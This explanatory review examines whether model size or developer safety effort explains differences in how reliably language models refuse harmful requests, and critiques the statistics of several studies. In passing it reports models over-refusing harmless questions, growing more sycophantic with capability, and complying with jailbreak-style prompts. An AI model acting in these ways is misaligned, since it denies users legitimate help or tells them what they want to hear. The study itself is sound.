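# Does model size or developer effort explain why some AI models are more harmless than others?

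## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to requests. Some people ask for things that could hurt others, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon, and most developers train their models to refuse such requests. Harmlessness is how reliably a model avoids helping with harmful requests, as measured by a given test. In several evaluations, larger models were more harmless than smaller ones.

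One explanation is that size itself makes a model safer, even if nothing else about the model changes. The other is that big models are safer because of who builds them. Very large models come from organisations with a great deal of money, staff and computing power, which can also pay for more safety training, more testing and better filters. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) raised this as an alternative to the size explanation. A list of model sizes and harmlessness scores is consistent with both explanations.

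Which explanation is right matters to anyone choosing a model. A clinic or small software firm may want a model that runs on its own machines, which means a small one. If harmlessness comes from size, a smaller model will be less harmless whoever made it, and the buyer will have to compensate with filters. If it comes from the developer's effort, the buyer can look for a small model from a careful developer. Similarly, the next, larger model should be safer more or less automatically if size is the cause. If effort is the cause, it will be safer only if the developer does the work again, and a developer that skips the work could release a model that is very capable but poorly guarded.

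### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. These weights are the model's parameters, and model size is the number of parameters, usually in the billions.

A study that ranks models by training compute or capability does not rank them by size, though the three are easy to confuse. Training compute is the number of calculations used in training. It grows with both the parameter count and the amount of text, so a small model trained for a long time can use as much compute as a large model trained briefly. Capability scores measure how well a model does on exams and practical tasks, and they can also rise without any growth in size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes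 that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation when the model is used.

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably decline harmful requests. Developers can remove some dangerous material from the text beforehand so that the model never learns it, but filtering that much text is expensive and error-prone.

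Refusals come mostly from post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. Developers show the model examples of good answers, which can include polite refusals of harmful requests. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as heavy in data and compute, and post-training as only moderately heavy in compute but very heavy in labour. Making a model larger therefore mainly requires more chips, while training it to refuse depends largely on people's work, though machine-generated training examples are reducing that work.

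Other safeguards are outside the model, in the system built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Such a system may include a filter that checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. Adding a filter does not change the model's parameters. A researcher who sends requests to an online service may therefore be testing the model and filter together, while one who downloads a model and runs it without a filter is testing only the model.

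### Two ways of counting harm

The simpler of the two main measures, the harmful-response rate, is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. If it does so for 40 requests out of 500, the rate is 8 per cent. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the prompts are designed to get past its refusals. Lower is safer on both measures, but a model that reliably declines plain requests may still answer harmful requests under attack.

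*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack success rate as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator, which may be a person or a program, judges successful. The paper separates two questions that this judgement can involve, whether the model did what the request asked and whether its output could cause harm. Some evaluators count every response that is not a refusal as a success, while others count only output that could plausibly do damage.

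A comparison of model sizes can depend on whether evaluators measure compliance or consequences. Suppose a small model agrees to write a computer virus but produces code that does not run. An evaluator measuring compliance records a harmful answer, while one measuring consequences may not. Under the second criterion, a small model can look safe simply because it is bad at the task. That inability does provide some safety, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse.

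A model that refused everything would score zero on both measures but be useless, so a low rate means more when researchers also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

### How size could matter, and how it could merely look that way

A developer's resources would make large models look more harmless than small ones even if size had no effect. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so developers with more money can build larger models. They can also put more effort into safety, which makes their models more harmless. Size may also affect harmlessness directly, and the dispute is about how much of the pattern this direct effect explains.

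Under the effort explanation, developer resources are a confounder, meaning that they affect both model size and harmlessness. Similarly, ice-cream sales and burglaries rise together in northern summers because warm weather raises both. If the effort explanation is right, adding parameters would not prevent harmful answers, just as closing ice-cream stands would not prevent burglaries.

A mediator is a step on the way from a cause to its effect. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give an example in which social and economic circumstances may influence diet, which may in turn affect heart disease. A researcher who wants to measure the whole effect of those circumstances should not cancel out differences in diet, because part of the effect comes through them. The researcher should, however, cancel out differences in a confounder, because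 leaving them in distorts the answer.

Safety effort could be either part of a confounding path or a mediator. If a developer spends heavily on safety because it is rich, the effort belongs to the confounding path, and the model's size is incidental. But a developer may also spend heavily because a particular model is powerful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions several developers that released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Those developers were responding to capability rather than size, but where greater size produces greater capability, the added effort is a mediator. Size would then have made the system safer by leading the developer to add safeguards. Schuler and colleagues warn that statistical analysis generally cannot establish which role a variable plays. Researchers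 have to decide that beforehand, from what they know of the subject.

Greater size might make a model more harmless without any decision by its developer to make it safer. A larger model may be better at working out what a request is for, and so may recognize harmful intent that a smaller model misses. It may also learn refusals from fewer examples. If so, size would make safety training more effective, but a large model with no refusal training would gain nothing this way.

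There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A model that is good at following instructions is also good at following harmful ones, and the skill used to write useful software can also be used to write malware. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a method for strengthening refusals, adds that more capable models understand adversarial prompts better, so they may comply with prompts that a weaker model would fail to follow. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems, says that more capable systems might resist attacks better even without extra safeguards, or might be easier to attack if the defences around them have not improved to match.

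These effects can cancel out. If better recognition removes about as many harmful answers as greater competence adds, a chart of size against harmfulness will be flat even though size affects harmfulness in both directions. The effects may also appear in different measures. Better recognition should help most visibly with plain requests, whereas a better grasp of adversarial prompts would raise the attack success rate.

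### Resources, safety effort and policy

"Developer resources" is a vague phrase, and much of the argument depends on defining it precisely. An organisation's total resources, the amount it devotes to making models harmless, and what it considers harmful can all vary separately.

Wealth lets a developer fund safety work but doesn't guarantee that it will. Al-Kaswan and colleagues, following the researcher Jan Leike, list three drawbacks of safety training: a model may get worse at ordinary tasks, development takes more work, and the release comes later. A rich company racing other rich companies has reasons to limit all three. It can also spread its effort unevenly, so two of its models may have had very different treatment. The UK AI Security Institute links the strength of safeguards to the effort and resources put into them, and to company decisions about which systems get the most advanced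 ones.

An organisation with little money can benefit from another developer's safety work. If it adapts a model that the developer has openly released, some of the original refusal training may survive. The organisation's budget is then a poor guide to how much work went into the model's refusals.

A developer's policy is separate from both model size and developer effort. According to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, Nous Research trains its models to follow instructions as closely and neutrally as possible, without refusing any request on moral grounds. Spending more money would not change the models' harmlessness scores unless the developer also changed this policy. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of language models, likewise attributes differences between developers to how highly they prioritize safety and how they balance it against usability.

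Careful developers can also disagree about what a model should answer. An explanation of the weaknesses in national plans against biological threats, for example, could help a student or a public-health official, but it could also help an attacker. After long thought, one developer may decide that its model should answer such a request, and another that its model should refuse. If a test's makers agree with the second developer, the first developer's model will lose points, and an analyst who treats the score as a measure of investment will conclude that the first developer invested too little.

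### What each explanation predicts

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need comparisons in which size and developer vary independently. Suppose one developer trains a small and a large model in the same way, including the safety training. If greater size makes models more harmless, the large model should give fewer harmful answers. If only developer effort matters, the two should score about the same.

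Suppose two developers release models of equal size, but one has put far more work into safety. Taken strictly, the size explanation predicts similar scores, while the effort explanation predicts that the model from the developer that did more will score clearly higher. A cleaner version of this test gives copies of one base model different safety training, so that size and pre-training are identical. *aiXamine* (2026), a framework for evaluating safety, security and privacy, compares models of different sizes within a family (models of one generation from one developer) and models that share a base but were fine-tuned differently.

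In practice, size and effort are harder to separate. The largest model in a family may be the flagship and get the most testing, in which case effort changes along with size. The small model may also have been trained by distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". If those outputs include refusals, the student can learn to refuse too. Equal scores within such a family would show that a small model can be as harmless as a large one, but not that it could have become so without training on the large one's outputs.

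The developer effect is the gap in harmlessness that remains between developers after accounting for model size. This gap does not directly measure how much each developer invested in safety, because models of equal size from different developers also differ in their training text, their design and their developers' policies, and any of these differences could produce part of it.

Both explanations could be true. Larger models could be somewhat safer within every family while developers also differ widely at any given size. The useful question is then how much each factor contributes. Large models usually come from wealthy developers, so the exceptions are the most informative cases. Small models from wealthy companies are easy to find, but very large models from organisations with little money are scarcer because pre-training is expensive. Many of these large models will be adaptations of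 a model that a richer developer built, so how often they refuse requests may reflect the work of both organisations.

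## Comparisons across many developers' models

The most direct way to look for a link between size and harmlessness is to send the same harmful requests to models from many developers and compare the results with the models' parameter counts. This can show whether larger models are more harmless on a given test, but it is much worse at showing why, because the large models differ from the small ones in who made them as well as in size.

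### Seventy models and 509 harmful requests

Al-Kaswan and colleagues at Delft University of Technology sent 509 harmful programming requests to 70 models and labelled each answer as harmful, refusal, harmless or warning. At one answer per request, that makes 35,630 answers, so the team labelled 1,000 by hand and trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to label the rest.

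Most of the results thus depend on the classifier. Random mistakes make differences between models, and any trend, look weaker than they are. Mistakes that depend on how a model writes are worse. For instance, a classifier that tended to mistake long, hedged answers for refusals would make larger models look safer if they write more such answers.

The team then calculated the correlation between model size and the share of each label. A correlation coefficient ranges from −1 (one quantity falls steadily as the other rises) to 1 (the two rise together), and 0 means there is no such relationship. The coefficient was −0.27 for harmful answers, 0.21 for refusals, −0.11 for warnings and −0.01 for harmless answers.

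The four shares add up to 100 per cent for every model. Harmless answers hardly changed with size and warnings fell slightly, so the larger models gave fewer harmful answers because they refused more often. Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, so this could be because the developers of large models train refusals more thoroughly, or because large models learn more from the same refusal training.

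Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggested that the makers of large models may do more safety work, but their data are not enough to tell whether model size or developer effort explains the difference in harmlessness.

### How strong the trend is

Squaring a correlation coefficient gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For harmful answers this is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.07, so size accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between models. For refusals it accounts for about 4 per cent. The remaining 93 per cent of the variation in harmful answers comes from everything else that differs between the models, including their developers' policies, their training text and their age, and from chance and the classifier's mistakes, so it can't all be credited to developers' effort.

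The average difference between small and large models can be large even when the correlation is weak, because the coefficient measures how closely the models follow the trend line, not how steep the line is. Suppose the largest models gave harmful answers 15 percentage points less often than the smallest, on average, while models of equal size differed from one another by as much as 40 points. The correlation would be weak, and size would be a poor guide for a buyer judging one particular model, but the 15-point difference would still matter to a company serving millions of users.

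The coefficient also depends partly on chance, since a different selection of models would have given a somewhat different value. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. The range narrows as the number of models grows, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues do not state how many remained after they left models of unknown size out of the correlations. They refer readers to their replication package, released in February 2025, for the full list of models. The table gives the interval for several possible numbers of models, using Fisher's transformation, a standard method for correlation coefficients.

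| Models with known size | 95 per cent interval around −0.27 |
|---|---|
| 70 | −0.47 to −0.04 |
| 60 | −0.49 to −0.02 |
| 50 | −0.51 to 0.01 |
| 40 | −0.54 to 0.05 |

Even with all 70 models, the interval barely excludes zero. With fewer than about 54, it would include zero, and the data would be compatible with no relationship. The evidence on refusals is weaker, since the interval around 0.21 runs from −0.03 to 0.42 even with 70 models.

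These intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats every model as independent evidence. Models from one family share much of their training text and often their refusal training. Testing five sizes of one model therefore teaches a researcher less about models in general than testing five models from five developers. If the 70 models carried only as much information as 40 unrelated ones, the bottom row of the table would apply even if every size were known.

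### Which models were in the sample

Some of the 70 models were fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone has trained further, and the makers of some fine-tunes wanted them to refuse nothing. Those models give harmful answers because of that choice rather than their size. Small organisations usually fine-tune small or medium-sized models, since adapting a large one takes more computing power. If that was true of this sample, the fine-tunes added harmful answers at the small end of the range and strengthened the trend. Comparing each fine-tune with its parent model avoids the problem, because the two have the same number of parameters.

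The size trend also leaves out the closed models, which developers offer only through an online service and whose sizes they mostly keep secret. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that including them would strengthen the trend, but that would be true only if the closed models in the study are large. The team excluded models above a price cap, and larger models tend to cost more to use, so many of the closed models in the study may be the small, cheap versions that developers sell alongside their flagships. If those models are both small and harmless, adding their true sizes would weaken the trend.

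The price cap may also have hidden part of a real trend. Excluding expensive models probably excluded some of the largest, and a narrower range of sizes usually weakens a correlation. The cap therefore makes the strength of the trend less certain without clearly supporting either explanation.

When a filter outside the model blocked a request or an answer, the study counted this towards the model's harmlessness. That is a sensible way to measure what a user of the service would receive. But developers of closed models can filter every request, so adding those models to the correlation would mix the effect of their filters into the apparent effect of size.

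### How a trend can appear without an effect of size

Even with a perfect sample, the main difficulty would remain that differences between developers can look like an effect of size. In an invented example, a wealthy developer releases models with 20, 70 and 400 billion parameters, and each answers 10 per cent of harmful requests. A poorer developer releases models with 2, 7 and 20 billion parameters, and each answers 30 per cent. Size makes no difference within either company. Across all six models, however, the correlation between size and the rate of harmful answers is −0.54, or −0.76 with size on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts as an equal step.

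Size cannot explain why one of the two models with 20 billion parameters answers three times as many harmful requests as the other. Fitting a single coefficient for size across all six models hides this difference. A regression that allows each developer its own average rate of harmful answers would find no effect of size here.

Differences between developers can also conceal a real effect of size. If the company with the largest models has a permissive policy, its models will give many harmful answers and pull the size coefficient towards zero, even if each model is safer than a smaller version would have been. Time can also confound the comparison. If models grew larger over the same years that developers improved their safety training, the improvement would appear to come from size.

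A correlation across developers is better suited to predicting harmlessness than to explaining it. If the Delft sample is typical, a large model picked at random will probably give slightly fewer harmful answers than a small one, whatever the reason. The prediction holds only while the mix of developers stays roughly the same.

### Seven models in longer conversations

*SAGE*, a Microsoft study from April 2025, reported no apparent trend in harmfulness with model size. It tested seven models from 2023 and 2024: two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two of Microsoft's own Phi-3, two models from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model had 900 conversations with a simulated user, another language model that pressed for sexual content, misinformation or violent content over up to seven turns. GPT-4o then judged all 6,300 conversations, including its own. Three human experts checked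 the judging method and agreed with it closely.

| Models | Conversations with a harmful answer | Conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) | 2.4–3.7% | 49–59% |
| GPT-4o (size not published) | 5.5–6.2% | 14–20% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 and 14 billion) | 6.6–11.5% | 19–25% |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 8.2–9.5% | 15–16% |

The ranges cover conversations with different maximum lengths. GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be the largest model, came second, while the safest models were fairly small. Llama 2 models had a low rate, but they refused in about half of all conversations, sometimes unnecessarily. One simulated user began by asking whether baking soda can shrink tumours, which a model can answer safely by correcting the mistake.

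The researchers combined the two measures by multiplying the share of conversations without a harmful answer by the share without a refusal. GPT-4o scored highest on this index, at 78 per cent, and the two Llama 2 models scored lowest, at 44 and 49 per cent. The larger model scored higher than the smaller one within Llama 2 and Phi-3, but slightly lower within the Mistral pair. The researchers suggest that smaller models may refuse more as a precaution, either because their developers intended it or because of how well the models learn from safety training. Measuring only the rate of harmful answers would not reveal this possible effect of size.

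Seven models are too few to show that a trend is absent. Even if the correlation among them were zero, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.75 to 0.75, which easily includes the Delft figure of −0.27. The evidence that model families differ is stronger, since the researchers found the Phi-3 and Mistral models significantly less safe than Llama 2. *SAGE* attributes these differences to developers' priorities, but the researchers did not measure priorities, budgets or hours of safety work, and other differences between the families could have contributed.

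The results are evidence against a simple link between a developer's wealth and the harmlessness of its models. Microsoft is far richer than Mistral, yet its Phi-3 models gave harmful answers about as often as Mistral's.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

The Delft and Microsoft researchers used different requests as well as different models, and the requests alone can change the direction of a trend. The clearest evidence comes from an older paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined how closely scores on safety tests follow a model's general capability.

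They first gave 24 base models and 22 chat models (models that have been through post-training) capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then found the weighted combination of test scores that captured the most variation between models. It accounted for 72 per cent of the variation among base models and 71 per cent among chat models, so they used it as a capability score. Finally, they gave the models many safety tests and calculated how each safety result correlated with the capability score. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to do better on safety.

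The capability score had a correlation of 0.96 with training compute, so Ren and colleagues write of safety improving or failing to improve "with scale". But their score is not a measure of model size. In a separate check with Meta's Llama 3.1 models, they found that a smaller model did better than a larger one on some safety tests.

Scores on tests of knowledge and judgement correlated strongly with capability. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.80 for ETHICS, which tests understanding of moral concepts, 0.83 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from common falsehoods, and 0.77 for SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safety. Capable models do well on these tests for the same reason they do well on medical exams, so a researcher who defined safety by these tests would find larger models much safer. More capable models did worse on sycophancy,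 the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with a correlation of −0.73.

Tests of what models do with harmful or risky requests gave a different picture:

| Test | What counts as safe | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, general harm | not complying with a plain harmful request | −0.42 | 0.24 |
| HarmBench, cybercrime | the same | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| HarmBench, misinformation | the same | −0.44 | −0.37 |
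| CybersecEval 2, MITRE | refusing to help with a cyberattack | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| CybersecEval 2, Instruct | writing secure code for an ordinary task | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.91 | −0.87 |

Among base models, the more capable ones gave more harmful answers on all of these tests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale makes a model safe without safety training. Part of the pattern may arise because weak base models often produce text too muddled to count as help. Among chat models, capability was mostly only weakly linked to harmful answers to plain requests, and for cyberattacks the more capable models gave fewer harmful answers. Post-training changed the relationship between capability and harmlessness, but the analysis doesn't separate the effect of extra effort by developers from capable models' greater ability to benefit from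 the same training.

The smaller correlations in the table are imprecise. With 22 models, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.6, and another chart in Ren and colleagues' paper shows 0.08 for the same HarmBench test. The models also came from only seven developers, and seven of the models were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. The 0.55 correlation for refusing cyberattacks is more reliable, with an interval of very roughly 0.2 to 0.8 before accounting for models from the same family.

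WMDP gives a negative figure almost by definition, because it tests hazardous knowledge and counts a high score as unsafe, and models that know more in general also know more of this. The two CybersecEval results are more interesting because they come from one set of tests and the same group of models. More capable chat models refused to help with cyberattacks more often, but they also wrote more insecure code in response to harmless requests. Using only one of these tests could therefore lead someone to conclude either that capability improves safety or that it damages it.

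Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, found a similar pattern between parameter count and insecure code. They asked models to write ordinary programs and varied how clearly they described the task. Among six openly released models, when the description was precise, size was little related to the share of working programs that contained a security flaw. Larger models tended to produce flawed code more often when the description was vague or contradictory. The researchers describe this as an association rather than an effect of size, because the models came from different families.

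There are two further reasons for caution. Wang and colleagues counted security flaws only in programs that worked. If larger models solved harder tasks that smaller ones failed, their working programs may have included more tasks where flaws are likely. The size figures are also questionable. The list of models gives Mixtral 8 billion parameters and Kimi K2 32 billion, but their totals are about 47 billion and about a trillion. Both models use only some of their parameters for any given piece of text. Counting all parameters would move Mixtral from second smallest of the six models to second largest, which could change the trend considerably.

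These results concern accidental flaws in code, not harmlessness as refusal tests measure it. A model could refuse every request for malware and still write flawed code for a shop's website.

Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, a newer and broader comparison, broadly agrees with the Delft study, concluding that larger models are generally safer. It covers more than 50 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and uses Phare, Giskard's own set of tests for problems such as bias, misinformation and harmful advice. However, larger models are less resistant to one group of attacks on safeguards because they are better at understanding the disguised requests.

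Giskard's results for capability are similarly mixed and partly update the 2024 analysis. More capable models were generally safer, with exceptions for bias, hallucination (producing plausible but false statements) and the same group of attacks. The hallucination result differs from that of Ren and colleagues, who found that more capable models hallucinated less on the tests they used. The general claim also looks weak in one of Giskard's charts, which plots safety against a rating based on users' preferences. The trend line accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation, though that figure may apply to only one test, because readers can switch the charts between tests.

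Giskard states a conclusion about size but reports no coefficient, so readers cannot compare the strength of its trend with the Delft figure of −0.27. The size comparison also includes models from Anthropic, which does not publish parameter counts, so at least some of the sizes must be estimates or broad categories. Giskard sells testing of AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although a finding that larger models are safer would not obviously help it sell tests.

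## Statistical methods for separating size from developer

A correlation across many developers' models, such as the Delft team's, mixes two comparisons: large models against small ones, and one company's models against another's. Researchers usually separate these with regression, which uses an equation to predict a model's harmful-response rate from several characteristics at once. Each coefficient shows how much the rate differs with one characteristic when the others stay the same. With suitable data, a researcher can estimate how much the rate changes with a tenfold increase in size among one developer's models, and how much two developers' rates differ at a given size.

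### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Developer B makes three small models and developer A makes three large ones.

| Developer | Parameters (billions) | log10 of that number | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 28% |
| B | 3.2 | 0.5 | 30% |
| B | 10 | 1 | 32% |
| A | 32 | 1.5 | 8% |
| A | 100 | 2 | 10% |
| A | 316 | 2.5 | 12% |

If an analyst ignores the developers and fits one line through all six models, size appears to reduce harmful answers substantially. The correlation is about −0.79, and the slope of −9.4 means that a model ten times larger gives harmful answers 9.4 percentage points less often.

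A second analyst adds a developer term, a variable that equals 1 for developer A's models and 0 for developer B's. The best-fitting equation is now:

rate = 28 + 4 × log10(size) − 26 × (developer term)

This equation reproduces all six rates exactly. A tenfold increase in size now goes with 4 points more harm. The developer effect is −26, meaning that the rates for developer A's models are 26 points lower than developer B's would be at the same size.

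The two analysts used the same data, and the formula for omitted-variable bias connects their answers. When a regression leaves out a relevant variable, the slope for size becomes the true slope plus the effect of the missing variable multiplied by how steeply that variable changes with size. Regressing the developer term on log size gives 0.514, so each tenfold increase in size is associated with a rise of about 51 percentage points in the probability that the model is developer A's. The pooled slope is therefore 4 + (−26 × 0.514) = −9.4.

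The bias disappears if either factor in the product is zero, that is, if the developers are equally careful or if neither tends to make larger models. If size had no effect, a gap of about 18 points between the developers would produce the whole slope of −9.4, because 18.2 × 0.514 is about 9.4. A researcher who can't observe safety effort can still use the formula to calculate how large the gap would have to be, and then judge whether that is plausible.

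### When the sizes do not overlap

The second analyst's equation fits perfectly, which makes its answer look more certain than it is. Developer B's largest model has 10 billion parameters and developer A's smallest has 32 billion, so their size ranges don't overlap. To compare them at 18 billion parameters, the equation extrapolates developer B's line to a larger size, which gives 33 per cent, and developer A's line to a smaller size, which gives 7 per cent.

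The same six points could also be explained by size alone, if models become much better at recognising harmful requests somewhere between 10 and 32 billion parameters, and harm rises slightly on either side of that threshold. The developer effect of −26 would then not be real. No statistical technique can choose between the two explanations using these data. Testing a 100-billion-parameter model from developer B would help greatly in deciding between them.

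Real studies can have less overlap than this. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared five open models from five developers. The largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, complied with harmful requests least often, and the smallest, Mistral Nemo with 12 billion, complied most often. *Unpredictable Safety* calls this ranking consistent with a benefit of scale but does not attribute it to parameter count, since the models also differ in training data and methods. A regression could not have separated size from developer here, because with one model per developer, the developer terms fit every score exactly and leave nothing from which to estimate the effect of size.

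The same thing happens to a lesser degree in larger samples. If the equation has a separate term for every developer, a developer with only one model contributes nothing to the size estimate, because the developer's term absorbs the model's score. Only developers with models of at least two sizes contribute, so a study of 60 models may base its size estimate on far fewer.

### Dividing the credit between size and developer

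When size and developer overlap, there is no single answer to how much of the difference between models each factor explains. In the invented example, considered separately, size accounts for 62 per cent of the variation in harmful-response rates and developer for 97 per cent, which adds up to 159 per cent.

A Shapley decomposition handles the overlap between size and developer by averaging. The analyst adds the factors to the equation in every possible order, records how much each one improves the fit when it is added, and takes the mean for each factor. The method is based on a game theory rule for dividing a jointly earned payment.

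| | Improvement if entered first | Improvement if entered second | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 62% | 3% | 32% |
| Developer | 97% | 38% | 68% |

The Shapley shares add up to 100 per cent, but size is assigned about a third of the variation even though larger models are slightly *more* harmful within each company. Nearly all of size's share arises because size helps predict which company made the model. A Shapley share doesn't show the direction of a factor's effect, and it measures how much the factor helps prediction rather than what would happen if the factor changed.

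*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applied this method to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether leading companies have private know-how or simply use more computing power. The study measures capability, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It does not measure harmlessness.

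The equation has three inputs. The first is the logarithm of training compute, which the researchers calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (small pieces of text). The second is the release date, grouped into three periods of roughly equal length, to capture progress that all developers share. The third is the developer, with separate terms for ten well-known companies and for small, medium and large groups of other developers. The researchers converted the test scores to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so that a straight line could fit them.

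Training compute accounted for 32 per cent of the differences in capability, the developer for about 14 per cent and the period for about 7 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent was specific to individual models. These shares depend heavily on which models are in the sample. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from the ten named companies, compute's share rose to 45 per cent. Across their samples, the developer's share ranged from 14 to 34 per cent.

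There is no good reason to expect the same split for harmlessness. More pre-training makes a model more knowledgeable almost by design, whereas refusals come mostly from post-training and depend on what the developer wants the model to refuse. The developer's share could therefore be much larger for harmlessness. The capability figures can't confirm that, but they do show some problems that a study of harmlessness would face.

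Models from the same company can differ widely. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as compute-efficient as models near the bottom. An average for each developer hides this variation. Safety work can be just as uneven, so a single developer term might describe none of a company's models well.

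The estimates are least certain for some of the companies people most want to know about. OpenAI's developer effect was 0.81 on the log-odds scale with a standard error of 0.69, and Anthropic's was 0.74 with a standard error of 0.66. Neither is clearly different from zero, the level of small developers. The developers of large closed models rarely publish model sizes or amounts of training data, so the researchers used outside estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. Leaving those models out did not change the broad pattern.

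*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It linked roughly 40 per cent of the variation in capability scores to model size and about 9 per cent to the contributor, a category that covers who submitted the model and how well they documented it. Most of Mertens and colleagues' data came from the same leaderboard, so the two analyses overlap and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

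They also point out that many entries are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a few base models, and so are not independent evidence. The relationship between size and raw scores was also unstable. Its reliability was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that the slope varied between groups of models by about as much as the average slope. If that were also true of harmlessness, a single coefficient for size would average over companies where size helps a lot and companies where it does nothing. Giving each developer its own slope would solve this, but it requires several models per developer.

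### A regression on harmlessness

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, ran a similar regression on harmlessness. They put 72 language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient someone else's medication. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The violation rate, the share of responses that did, is a harmful-response rate for a specialised setting. It ranged from 6 to 98 per cent across the models.

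The regression covered 45 open models with known sizes and included the logarithm of size, the release date and the model's family. Nakao and Takemoto use "family" more broadly than usual, to cover several generations of models that share a name, such as Llama or Qwen, and medical fine-tunes of those models by other organisations. In practice, family is a proxy for the developer of the base model.

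Larger and newer models both had lower violation rates. A model one standard deviation above average in log size had a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower (95 per cent interval about 5 to 15). For release date, the difference was 13 points (95 per cent interval about 9 to 18). After accounting for size and date, the estimated variation between families was zero.

There are several reasons not to take this result at face value. If it holds, knowing a model's developer does not help predict how harmless it is once an analyst knows its size and age, which would be strong evidence against the effort explanation.

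The equation treats differences between families as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width, instead of giving each family its own fixed term. Four families provide very little information about that width, and Nakao and Takemoto call the estimate suggestive rather than conclusive. When the estimated width is zero, the adjustment has no effect and the equation becomes an ordinary regression on size and date. The coefficient for size therefore still includes comparisons between one developer's large models and another's small ones, which the adjustment was supposed to remove.

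The regression may also have attributed some of the developer effect to release date. Llama models averaged a violation rate of about 81 per cent, and all 17, including those with 70 billion parameters, were above 60 per cent. The study's general-purpose Llama models all came out in 2024, while its Qwen and Gemma models include releases from as late as 2026. The regression can attribute Llama's poor results to age, but Meta's training choices would produce the same pattern. Nakao and Takemoto first interpret the large Llama models' results as a sign that training matters more than size, but later conclude that size and age largely explain the differences between families.

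The sample also provides little evidence about the effect of a developer's wealth, because the base models all come from extremely rich companies: Meta, Alibaba, Google and Microsoft. Fourteen of the study's open models are medical fine-tunes of other models it tested, so the 45 models provide fewer than 45 independent observations.

The study shows that larger open models were more harmless at a given age, at least on this test. This goes further than the Delft correlation, which didn't adjust for time, but it doesn't show that the developer makes no difference.

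### The claim that developers matter 57 times more

Failure-First, a research project that tests AI systems with adversarial prompts and publishes the results on its own website, claims the opposite. Its analysis of 21 models from 12 providers reports that the provider explains 65.3 per cent of the variation in attack success rates, while parameter count explains 1.1 per cent. It concludes that the provider is 57.5 times more predictive than size.

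Much of the 65.3 per cent would be there even if the provider made no difference. If the 21 models were assigned at random to 12 imaginary companies, each company's average would still be close to its own models' scores, because so few scores make up each average. At least three of the real providers had only one model in the analysis, since 12 providers with two models each would need 24, and for those providers the average is identical to the model's score.

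The share of variance that a categorical variable is expected to explain by chance alone is (k − 1)/(n − 1), where k is the number of categories and n is the number of models. With 12 providers and 21 models, that is 11/20, or 55 per cent. Size is a single number, so its expected share is 1/20, or 5 per cent. Provider would therefore be expected to explain more of the variance than size even if neither were related to harmlessness.

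The standard correction for this, adjusted R-squared, reduces the provider's share from 65 to about 23 per cent. If each model counts as one observation, random assignment would produce a share of 65.3 per cent or more about one time in four, whereas the usual threshold for statistical significance is at most one in twenty. A correction would reduce the share for size to zero, so the provider may still matter more, but the ratio of 57.5 is not a meaningful estimate of how much more.

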